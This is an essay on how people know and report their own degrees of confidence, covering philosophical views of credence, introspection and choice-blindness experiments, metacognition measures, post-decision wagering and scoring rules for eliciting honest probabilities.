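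Dogramaci's extension of the transparency method avoids these counterexamples by using the expressivist reading that Tang sets aside. When asked about the coin, Ida can say "It's fifty-fifty" without meaning anything about the coin's physical tendencies, and then conclude that she is about 50% confident. Tang is right that she hasn't discovered this by studying the coin, but that needn't matter to a listener who wants to know her credence. This doesn't explain why she says "fifty-fifty" and not "sixty-forty". Her credence has to shape her words reliably, and explaining how it does so is much the same task as explaining how a scanner works.

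If an interviewer asks Ida for "the probability of heads", she might answer "either 0 or 1, I don't know which". That would be a correct answer about the coin's chance of landing heads, and the interviewer would be wrong to treat it as a failure to report her credence.

### If credences are thoughts about evidential probability

A more direct reply to Tang is that credences just are thoughts about how strongly the evidence supports something. If so, a person who knows what she thinks about the evidence already knows her credence. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, defend a version of this view on which being 60% confident of rain is the same thing as believing that rain is 60% likely. They use "likely" in an everyday sense that depends on the person's epistemic position.

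This would explain why it seems valid to reason, "I think the Lakers will probably win, so I'm confident that they will." It would also explain why someone who can't say how confident she is that they will win probably can't say how likely she thinks it is either. And a credence would be exactly as precise as the belief about probability. Someone who believes that a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads has a precise credence, while someone who believes only that rain is "quite likely" has a vague one.

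The standard objection is Jason Konek's, which *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) calls the Inscrutable Evidence Argument. In Lennertz's version of the example, Amy is expecting a package. She knows that a post office computer sent it out for delivery if and only if the last digit of an enormous prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, is 1 or 3. She knows that a prime of that size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. Yet she knows that her evidence settles whether it was sent out, since the digit follows from the arithmetic. She therefore believes that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1, and she doesn't believe that it is 0.5.

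(The calculation is short. The last digits of the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so the power ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1. The package arrived.)

Moon and Jackson discuss a case like this and reply that the person's total evidence includes the fact that some of her evidence is hard to read. Her evidence as a whole favors neither side, so she can believe that the probability is about 0.5. This fits their everyday sense of "likely". In their example, Fred can truly say, before doing the calculation, that 567 × 123 is very unlikely to be 69,741, even though it is. The reply is fairly convincing about Amy. But if what is "likely" for her depends on which calculations she has managed to do, it is harder to define evidential support without mentioning how confident she is.

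Lennertz takes a different approach, which Moon and Jackson also mention. He distinguishes believing something from merely accepting it. Stalnaker's historian, for example, accepts statements that he believes are false. Zelda, who has complicated views about tipping, calculates the tip several times and keeps getting either $45 or $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, although she believes $50 is wrong. Similarly, Amy can accept that the probability of delivery is 50% while believing that it is really 0 or 1. Her acceptance would explain why she takes a bet at even odds or phones a neighbor to check the porch.

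Lennertz shows that his reply works whether or not accepting a probability counts as having a credence. If it does, Amy has a credence of 0.5 after all. If only beliefs count, she has no such credence but acts as though she did, which is why people mistakenly attribute one to her. He sees some reason to think that only beliefs count, since credences are supposed to obey the rules of probability and it isn't obvious that what people accept has to be consistent. For example, someone who accepts both that delivery is 45% likely and that it is 55% likely may come to no harm if either figure would lead her to phone the neighbor.

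If Lennertz's preferred answer is right, Amy is wrong about herself when she says "I'm 50% confident that it has come", though she is being as careful as anyone could be. It also isn't clear why she should accept 50% instead of 20%. The natural explanation is that she is as confident that the number ends in 1 or 3 as that it ends in 7 or 9. That even balance looks like the credence that Lennertz says she lacks. He could answer that she splits the difference for convenience, as Zelda does. But if Amy half remembered someone saying that the prime ends in 1, she would accept a higher figure while still believing that the evidential probability is 0 or 1, and the obvious reason would be that her confidence had gone up.

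Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, also hold that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities, but on their version the truth of such a belief depends on the evidence of whoever assesses it. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, objects to both this version and Moon and Jackson's. We can understand someone who bets heavily on a claim, says she is confident of it, and also judges that her evidence gives it little support, even if her credence perhaps ought to match that support. If her credence were just her judgment about the evidence, this description wouldn't make sense. The objection seems right, and it counts against reading a person's credence straight from her opinion of the evidence.

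### Credences about credences

If people can be wrong or unsure about their credences, they can have credences about those credences. For example, P(P(*q*) = 0.95) = 0.9, where P stands for a person's credences, means she is 90% confident that her credence in *q* is 0.95.

Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, starts from a worry that goes back to David Hume, that doubts of this kind would wear confidence away. Suppose a traveler has a credence of 0.95 that she will catch her train, and is 90% confident that this is her credence. If it isn't, she expects it to be lower, about 0.5 on average. Taking each possible credence at face value, she gets

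0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

So her confidence about the train should apparently drop from 0.95 to 0.905, only because she isn't sure what that confidence was. If she then wonders whether she is 90% confident about her own credence, her confidence about the train may drop again, and so on.

Doubt about one's credence doesn't always have this effect. If the traveler divides the remaining 10% evenly between 0.93 and 0.97, the average is still 0.95. But when someone's best estimate of her credence is close to 1, the true value can be further below that estimate than above it.

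Parent offers a partial solution. He holds that, by psychological law, a person who says "The probability of *p* is *n*" in a "reflex-like" way is expressing her own judgment. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly, someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance, unless she has better information. So if the traveler is rational and finds herself saying that the probability is 95%, her credence is 0.95. Hearing herself say it can give her a reason to be certain that this is her credence, which would keep the erosion from starting.

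This would cover many ordinary statements about the future. It doesn't seem to cover Ida, who won't say by reflex that the coin's chance of landing heads is 50%, because she knows it isn't. The traveler may also have some doubt that she is being rational, and it is hard to see how she could then be completely certain of her credence.

The traveler's calculation used the rule

P(*q* given P(*q*) = *n*) = *n*,

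which Roush, following David Christensen, calls Self-Respect. The idea is that having a certain credence is no reason to have a different one. The rule sounds harmless, but it implies that anyone who is certain that her credence is *n* must be right. Many philosophers have accepted it, partly because breaking it seems to expose a person to a sure loss, meaning a set of bets that she considers fair but that costs her money however things turn out.

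A version of Hilde is 50% confident that her credence in rain is 0.7, and on the supposition that it is 0.7, her credence in rain is 0.9. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if her credence turns out not to be 0.7. If it is 0.7, he buys the ticket back for 70 cents, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. He also sells her a ticket for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if her credence is 0.7. Overall, she loses 15 cents if her credence is 0.7 and 5 cents if it isn't.

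Roush replies that following Self-Respect isn't the only way to escape the bookmaker. Hilde loses because she has two prices for the same ticket. She could instead treat the bare fact that she has a certain credence as irrelevant to the weather:

P(*q* given P(*q*) = *n*) = P(*q*).

If her credence is 0.7, her price for the refundable ticket is then also 70 cents, and if it is 0.9, both prices are 90 cents. She never has two prices at once, and she doesn't have to know what her credence is. Roush limits the rule to cases in which the person has no other relevant views about probabilities, such as a view about how reliable her judgment is. The rule also stops the erosion in the traveler's case. Whatever she supposes her credence about the train to be, her credence given that supposition is 0.95, so the average is also 0.95.

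There is a simpler argument that a rational person must know her credences, which Roush traces to Soshichi Uchii. Suppose Hilde's credence in rain is 0.7 but she is 95% confident that it is 0.9. She will pay 95 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if her credence is 0.9. Since it is 0.7, she is bound to lose her money. Roush compares this to betting on a coin that has already landed under a cup. A person who bets on heads is bound to lose if the coin shows tails, but nobody would call her irrational, because for all she knew, it showed heads. Hilde's credence likewise could have been different, and she loses because she does not know what it is.

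The comparison seems right. Someone who pays $1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly $1 could see her mistake without learning anything new, but Hilde would have to find out something about herself to see hers. So a person can badly misreport a credence without being incoherent, and checking whether her numbers fit together won't necessarily expose the mistake. As Roush notes, the rules of probability don't even forbid a person to be confident of something and also confident that she isn't confident of it.

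Uncertainty about oneself can even be useful. Roush imagines a hiring committee member who may be biased against women. If she is sure that she isn't, she takes no precautions. If she is unsure, she removes the names from the applications, which takes a little effort but protects her choice from possible bias. Roush assigns payoffs to the quality of the hire and to being right about oneself, though she says the values are arbitrary apart from their order. The totals are as follows.

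| | Sure that she is unbiased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| She is unbiased | 4 | 1 |
| She is biased | −3 | 3 |

With these numbers, being unsure is better on average if the probability that she is biased is more than one third.

### How precise a report could be

A person who knew only that she was more confident of one thing than of another couldn't put a number on either credence. Dogramaci thinks that people can often be more precise, because ordinary language expresses ratios as well as rankings. Someone who says that a die is half as likely to land on an even number as on some number from 1 to 6 is saying that her first credence is half her second. If she is certain that it will land on one of the six, her credence in an even number is 0.5. People can also express a range of ratios, as in Swanson's example "It's between two and three times likelier that it rained than that it snowed."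 If the speaker is sure that exactly one of these happened, her credence in rain is between 2/3 and 3/4.

Dogramaci admits that this works best when the possibilities divide neatly. It's much less clear how someone could tell by introspection that her credence in either the home team or the visitors winning equals her credence in a home win plus her credence in a visitors' win.

Comparisons can produce numbers even there. Schwarz is drawn to the view that a credence isn't numerical in itself, and that numbers measure how a person's confidence in one thing compares with her confidence in others. Comparisons with a 100-ticket lottery can bracket Petra's credence, just as they can bracket a credence inferred from preferences. Suppose she is more confident that it rained than that the winning ticket is among the first 25, but less confident that it rained than that the winning ticket is among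 the first 35. Then "about 30%" is a faithful report. She needs only to recognize which of two things she is more confident of, and either a simple scanner or her inner speech could let her do that.

Adding tickets to the lottery would narrow the range only as long as Petra's comparisons stayed steady. If she hesitates over every number of tickets from 26 to 34, a lottery of a million tickets won't help. The imprecision may be in her scanner, in her words or, as a constitutive theorist would say, in the credence itself. Her hesitation would feel the same to her in each case.

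Inferring a credence from behavior will also usually give a wide range, because few actions depend on whether a probability is 28% or 32%. Looking outward can give an exact number when the odds are known, as with a lottery ticket, but that number accurately reports the person's credence only if her confidence matches the odds.

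## Experiments on human confidence and introspection

Carruthers's theory predicts that people will sometimes be sincerely wrong about their own minds, and psychologists have found such mistakes since the 1970s. In most of the famous experiments, though, they asked people why they chose something, not how sure they were of anything.

### Reports of reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

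Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own judgments by considering which causes are plausible. The knit of a stocking seems like a good reason to prefer it, but its place on a table doesn't. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how details like these would affect them.

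For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the real effects and 0.89 with the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report isn't evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. (Critics have disputed the statistics, and one reanalysis of this study found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.)

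In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that nobody had built a research program on this work. Their own contribution is choice blindness, first reported in 2005. Participants looked at 15 pairs of female faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked why they had picked it, but on three trials he used a card trick to hand them the other picture. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

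According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues later found choice blindness in supermarket shoppers tasting jam from double-ended jars and in people making moral decisions. But counting only the swaps people report may exaggerate choice blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from people's pupils and behavior that they covertly detect swaps.

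### Why this leaves confidence open

Nisbett and Wilson are skeptical about people's access to their own mental processes, but they grant that people have direct access to much private content, including what they are attending to and what they currently sense. They also accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. A shopper could therefore be right about which stockings she prefers, and how strongly, but wrong about why. Likewise, a builder could be right that she is 90% confident of finishing by June but wrong that counting the weeks made her confident, if the client's hopeful expression did so instead.

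Choice blindness comes closer to the question about credence, because people endorse the opposite of what they chose. But nobody asked them how much they preferred the face they chose, and a person with only a slight preference could easily lose track of it. People may also change their minds. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people sometimes come to like the swapped option more within seconds. If so, both the original choice and the later endorsement could match what the person preferred at the time.

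Some older studies that Nisbett and Wilson review are more troubling. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat was fake and stayed steady when snakes appeared. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. But when asked how frightened they were of snakes, they did not report being less afraid. Most comparable experiments that changed people's behavior had no significant effect on what they said about their feelings or motives.

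According to a theory that defines mental states by their effects on action, the snake-fearing participants misreported their fear. But their reports may have been accurate, because how near someone will go to a snake also depends on how brave she wants to look, just as a bet depends on more than credence.

In another of these studies, by Bem and McConnell, students who wrote an essay against their own opinion, apparently by free choice, tended to shift toward the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Students in a control group remembered accurately. Jackson suggested asking people whether they already had a given level of confidence or formed it in response to the question, but people might make the same mistake here and sincerely say they already had it when they didn't.

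### Measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy

Experimenters can't observe a participant's credence directly to check her report against it, so they usually compare the report with whether she was right. A typical participant answers hundreds of two-choice questions, such as whether a display contains more X's or O's, and rates her confidence after each one. Her rating is in effect a stated credence that her answer was correct.

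In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish metacognitive bias from metacognitive sensitivity in confidence ratings. Bias is how confident a person tends to be, given how well she does the task. Sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

| | Maya, high | Maya, low | Leo, high | Leo, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 | 40 | 144 | 16 |
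| Wrong answers | 15 | 25 | 33 | 7 |

Leo and Maya are equally accurate, but Leo reports high confidence 177 times and Maya 135 times, so they differ in bias. Maya's ratings are more informative. She is right 89% of the time when she reports high confidence and 62% when she reports low confidence, while Leo is right 81% and 70% of the time, respectively.

Comparing people on different tasks is harder, because sensitivity depends on how well someone does the task itself. A person who is only guessing can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, since she gets the right ones by luck. Meta-*d*′ was designed to deal with this problem. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each display produces a noisy internal signal favoring one answer or the other.

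1. Estimate *d*′, the average distance between the signals from the two kinds of display, in units of the noise. If both kinds are equally common and the person favors neither answer, 80% accuracy gives a *d*′ of about 1.68.
2. Imagine an ideal rater, who reports high confidence whenever the signal is far enough from the point where she would switch answers. For any given *d*′, the theory determines how well her ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones.
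3. Find the *d*′ that an ideal rater would need in order to produce the person's actual ratings. This is meta-*d*′.
4. Divide meta-*d*′ by *d*′ to get the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

Maya gives high confidence to 75% of her right answers and 37.5% of her wrong ones. An ideal rater with the same *d*′ who gave high confidence to 75% of right answers would also give it to about 38% of wrong ones, so Maya's meta-*d*′ is about 1.7 and her M-ratio is about 1. Leo gives high confidence to 90% of his right answers and 82.5% of his wrong ones. An ideal rater with a *d*′ of only 0.78 would produce the same percentages, so Leo's meta-*d*′ is 0.78 and his M-ratio is about 0.46.

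Leo's low ratio doesn't show that he misreports his confidence, because he may really feel sure almost every time. Or his confidence may follow his accuracy quite well, while his threshold for calling it "high" shifts from one question to the next. Fleming and Lau point out that meta-*d*′ can't distinguish a shifting threshold from extra noise in the evidence behind the rating. This is a serious limitation here, because we want to know whether the fault is in Leo's reporting, as with a shifting threshold, or in his confidence itself, as with noisy evidence.

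Maya's high ratio is more informative. When the displays are all about equally difficult, changes in her confidence from one question to the next come mostly from her own internal state. An observer who saw only the displays couldn't tell which ones she would get wrong, but her ratings give a fair indication. Her ratings meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, which the shoppers' explanations didn't. A careful experimenter would also give the observer Maya's response times, since she may hesitate when she is unsure.

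### How good the measures are

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using six existing datasets, all from two-choice tasks. *metasignal* (2026), which presents software for computing such measures, calls this the first broad empirical comparison.

To check that each measure was sensitive to the quality of people's confidence ratings, Rahnev deliberately spoiled a small share of them, lowering confidence by one point if the answer was right and raising it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one data set, spoiling 2% of the trials reduced the average meta-*d*′ from 1.14 to 0.98. Meta-*d*′ rose steeply when the task got easier, as expected. The M-ratio removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected.

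The measures were much less stable from day to day than within a session. With 100 trials per estimate, scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlated above 0.83 on every measure. But Rahnev also compared scores from different days, for 70 people who each did the task on six days. The reliability of the M-ratio was then only 0.42 even with 400 trials, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that the M-ratio's reliability was quite poor at the usual numbers of trials. A person's average confidence, by contrast, had a reliability above 0.86 across days.

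Someone who sounds confident on Monday will probably sound confident on Thursday, but her M-ratio on Monday is a poor predictor of how well her confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones on Thursday. These experiments can show that people's ratings carry information about their own accuracy, but they are a weak basis for certifying a particular person as a good reporter. Rahnev cautions that the day-to-day result comes from a single data set and that all his data concern perception. He expects the findings to extend to areas such as memory and problem solving, but that needs checking, especially for opinions about matters such as whether a roof will be finished by June.

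### Replacing reports with bets

People may report their confidence carelessly, and "8 out of 10" may mean different things to different people. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed post-decision wagering to avoid both problems. A participant answers a question and then bets a small or a large amount that the answer was right, winning the stake if it was and losing it if it wasn't. If her credence that she was right is *p*, her expected gain is (2*p* − 1) times the stake, so she maximizes it by betting high whenever *p* is above 0.5.

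Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes experiments in which Persaud and his colleagues had people bet on their own answers. Brain damage had left one patient, known as GY, able to detect things he said he couldn't see. He correctly judged whether a faint pattern was present on 70% of trials, but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. In another task, participants memorized strings of letters and then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden rules. They were right 81% of the time, but bet high after only 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones. Persaud and his colleagues concluded that people can make accurate decisions without being aware that they are accurate.

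The trouble is that many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. If a loss matters λ times as much as an equal gain, a large bet is attractive only when *p* is greater than λ(1 − *p*), or in other words when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated an average λ of 2.74 in their participants. With that value, this simplified formula gives a threshold of about 0.73. Someone who was 70% sure of her answer would bet low, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that she thought she was guessing.

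Fleming and Dolan had 13 people judge whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger amount that varied from £1 to £10. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, though they were just as good at recognizing the words. When the letters were hardest to see, larger stakes also made the bets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Colin Clifford and colleagues had already shown that GY's pattern of bets could arise even if he based his answers and his bets on the same sensory evidence. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, replies that GY used that evidence profitably in his answers but not in his bets, and that this is difficult to explain unless he lacked awareness. But a dislike of losing also seems to explain it, if he was about 70% sure of his answers.

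*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared bets with reports of confidence, using 70 students and a similar letter task. One group bet one or two sweets on each answer, and the other said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. The gap in accuracy between high and low confidence was 10.5 percentage points for bets and 15.2 for reports, which was not a significant difference. Students who bet chose the low option 63% of the time, compared with 46% for those who reported. Among students who bet, the more risk-averse also appeared less aware of what they knew, but no such relationship was detected among those who reported.

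Dienes and Seth then gave thirty other students a bet with no possible loss. The students chose whether to try to win a sweet by having classified a string correctly or by drawing the winning card from a shuffled pair. Aversion to risk no longer had a measurable effect. The students chose the card on 28% of trials, and on those trials 58% of their classifications were correct. This suggests that they knew more than they realized, but not that they misreported their credence. If a student's credence was 50%, choosing the card expressed it accurately, even though the credence itself was slightly too low.

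Bets can also change when confidence doesn't. In the experiments in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people bet more after a losing streak, but their stated confidence didn't rise. An experimenter who had only the bets might have concluded that losing made people more confident. More careful payment schemes avoid some of these problems, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think that a simple wager measures confidence better than asking people how confident they are.

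### "Fifty-fifty" and other round numbers

A person who knows how confident she is still has to put a number on it. Most people would say "60%" for anything from about 0.55 to 0.65. Rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by five points at most, which hardly matters in the middle of the scale but can matter a lot near the ends. Someone who rounds 0.97 to "100%" or 0.03 to "0%" has claimed a certainty she doesn't have. Many experiments also force participants to round by limiting the response options, for example to "high" or "low".

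When surveys ask about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, the answers show a conspicuous spike at 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the spike to people who used "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea. It appeared when people could write in any number and vanished when the survey offered an explicit scale of options. The format probably changed people's answers without changing how likely they thought the event was.

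People who answer "50" because they don't know can badly distort a survey's average. Suppose 80 people put their risk of some disease at 10%, and another 20 answer "50" for this reason. The average is 18%, almost double what the people with an opinion believe. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, therefore looked at ways of redistributing the excess 50s. This may correct a survey's totals, but it can't show which individuals meant 50%.

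Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. The second question could distinguish a "50%" for a well-tested euro from a "50%" for a weathered coin whose chances are unknown. But "don't know" answers may mean different things. One person may have no credence at all, while another may have a vague one that leans toward "unlikely", so her "50%" would misreport it.

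### Whether the question finds the confidence or creates it

A person who states a credence might be reporting a level of confidence she had before anyone asked, or she might be forming it on the spot, as a builder may do when a client asks about a date the builder has never considered.

Maya's ratings seem to support reading off, because they depend on how strong her evidence was on each trial, which was settled before she gave a rating. But the experimenter had told her that she would have to rate every answer, so she had a reason to keep track of how strong the evidence was. The ratings also don't show that she had a definite degree of confidence before she used the scale. The strength of a signal could be stored in her brain and become a credence only when she evaluates it.

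Some evidence suggests that confidence takes processing beyond what produces the answer. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes a model by Fleming and Daw in which separate but connected processes produce an answer and assess it. This could help explain "blind insight", a finding reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Show “Blind Insight” Into Decision Making Performance*. Some people's decisions were no better than chance, yet their confidence indicated whether they were right as reliably as it did for people who decided accurately. If confidence came only from the signal behind the decision, theirs should not have indicated whether they were right.

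The strongest evidence for construction comes from a card game in Persaud's wagering study. Players drew from four decks, two that made money overall and two that lost it. They came to favor the good decks, but typically drew at least 30 more cards from them before betting heavily. In another version, the experimenters stopped the game every ten cards and asked the players to say everything they knew about it. These players began betting well at about the time they began choosing well.

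The questions apparently changed what the players were ready to bet on. If so, a player's report on the tenth card could accurately describe her confidence after she had thought about the question but not her confidence a minute earlier. A critic could say that the questions only made existing confidence easier to act on. Even then, an experimenter who wants to know how people behave when they aren't asked should question only some of them and compare the two groups. Confidence that someone forms while answering a question is still real. If the builder works out that June is 90% likely and cancels the extra weeks of scaffolding, then her credence is now 90%, whatever it was before the client spoke.

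## Whether people's stated probabilities match their choices

An experimenter who watches someone choose between a large bet and a small one can learn at most whether that person's credence is above or below some threshold. Economists usually want the number itself, so they ask people for a probability, pay them more the closer it turns out to be to the truth, and use the answers to explain what people do. This method assumes that the payment gets people to report their real credences and that those credences guide their choices, but experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

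### Paying for an honest number

Hilde announces a 90% chance of rain, although her credence is 0.7. Suppose a client pays her $1 for each forecast, minus a penalty equal to the square of her error, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she reports *r*, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it doesn't. With a credence of *p*, she expects to lose

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

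The second term on the right depends only on her credence, so her report can't change it. The first term is 0 if she reports her credence and positive otherwise. If her credence is 0.7, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 21 cents and reporting 90% has one of 25 cents, so exaggerating costs her an average of 4 cents a day.

Economists call this the quadratic scoring rule, and Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces it to a 1950 paper by Brier. The squaring matters because if the client simply paid *r* dollars on wet days and 1 − *r* dollars on dry ones, Hilde would expect to earn 0.3 + 0.4*r* dollars and would do best to announce 100%.

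Healy also explains what proper scoring rules have in common, following a 1971 paper by Savage. Each possible report amounts to a bet that pays one sum if it rains and another if it doesn't. On a graph of Hilde's expected earnings against her credence, each bet is a straight line. A rule is strictly proper if the lines are the tangents of a curve that bends upward throughout. At any credence, the highest line is then the one that touches the curve there, which is the line for the honest report. The quadratic rule comes from the curve 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), and other curves that bend upward throughout give other strictly proper rules.

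The derivation assumes that Hilde cares only about her expected earnings. Suppose the client pays up to $100 instead of $1, and her credence in rain is 0.8. Suppose also that she values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. Honestly reporting 80% earns her $96 if it rains but only $36 if it doesn't. Reporting 74% earns her about $3 less if it rains and about $9 more if it doesn't, which makes it roughly her best report. The client would then underestimate her confidence.

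Hossain and Okui designed the binarized scoring rule to fix this. Under their rule, a person who reports a credence of *r* wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. Since she gets either the prize or nothing, how she values sums in between doesn't matter, and she should make her overall chance of winning as large as possible. The table gives the chances of winning for someone with a credence of 0.8 that a red urn was chosen rather than a blue one.

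| Report | Chance if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

She has to weight the two chances by her credence and add them up to get the last column. Healy points out that the rule rewards honesty only if people combine their own credences with stated chances in this way, and that most experiments outside scoring rules suggest they don't. The penalty for a small lie is also tiny, since reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point.

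### When the experimenter knows the probability

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the binarized rule brings out honest reports by telling people the probability in advance. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a random draw would pick a red urn over a blue one, such as 8 in 10. They then reported the probability that the draw had picked the red urn, under the binarized rule with a prize of $8. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning.

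One group of students could also see the chances of winning attached to each report, as in the table, and 41.5% of their reports differed from the true probability. A second group never saw these chances, and only 21.7% of its reports were wrong. The difference was larger when the true probability wasn't 50%, with 52.8% of reports wrong in the first group and 20.3% in the second.

The first group's wrong reports tended to be too close to 50%. When the true probability was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, 54% of the wrong reports were between it and 50%, while 33% were between it and the nearer end of the scale. The second group's errors showed no such tendency. A third group wasn't told the chances at first but learned after each round what their reports had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

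The table suggests why. Someone who moves from 80% to 70% gives up 5 points of winning chance if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue, which can look like a good trade to anyone who doesn't weight the two changes by how likely each urn is. One student explained that staying near 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among the pairs of winning chances, without asking for a belief. Most people still didn't choose the best pair, and more of them erred toward an even pair than toward a lopsided one. Students' risk aversion didn't predict their errors.

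A student who knows the chance is 80% but reports 70% has given an unfaithful report, and the payment meant to encourage honesty caused it. She may not have been trying to deceive anybody. She may have used the slider to choose a gamble rather than to report a belief.

Payment details also affect the probabilities people report for ordinary opinions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. People added numbers in groups of four, then judged how likely they were to have come first. When the payment details were hidden, men put their chances about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When the details were visible, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

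Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the lean toward the center. This makes an analysis error less likely, but it can't show that other people would behave the same way. For a new test in October 2025, Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 people at a conference about the UK National Lottery, but the registry records a final sample of eight and gives no results.

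Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* presents the more serious challenge. Students answered questions alone and also in pairs, and each pair had to agree on a number by typing messages to each other. If people were shading their answers to improve their odds, the pairs should have discussed it in their messages. Asked the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar of 20 marbles, 12 of them red, only 3% of students working alone under the binarized rule gave a wrong answer, and none of the pairs did. For a coin toss, the figures were 15% and 7%. Coders found that 8 of the 61 pairs under this rule had knowingly departed from a belief they had stated.

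Healy and Kagel then tried the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. Ninety percent of the students working alone still truthfully said 60% for the jar, though saying 100% would have given them a better chance of the prize.

Healy and Kagel list many differences between the two studies. For instance, their students typed in a number, while those in Pittsburgh clicked on a slider, which may have made answers less exact. The slider can't fully explain the difference in results, because the Pittsburgh students who didn't see the chances used it too and made half as many errors. Healy and Kagel also suggest that the Pittsburgh screens drew too much attention to the payments, which seems more plausible. If so, the difference in results has less to do with how honest people are than with how easily a display of odds distracts them from answering honestly.

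Both give some reason not to show the arithmetic on screen. Healy and Kagel prefer a list of simple choices, explained only in the instructions. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with some stated probability, and the person says at which row she would switch from the first to the second. She only has to judge which option in a row is better, much as Petra did when she compared rain with a lottery of 100 tickets.

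In online studies, it may be better to ask people for their beliefs without using complex payment schemes. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that two theoretically sound schemes took more mental effort than simply asking. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of the paper, neither scheme made reports more accurate on average, and the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors, even among people who were good with numbers.

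### What people say and how they play

Most beliefs worth studying are about events with no known probability, so experimenters often check people's stated probabilities against their choices. Games are useful for this because what a player should do depends on what she expects her opponent to do. An action is a best response to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff given that belief.

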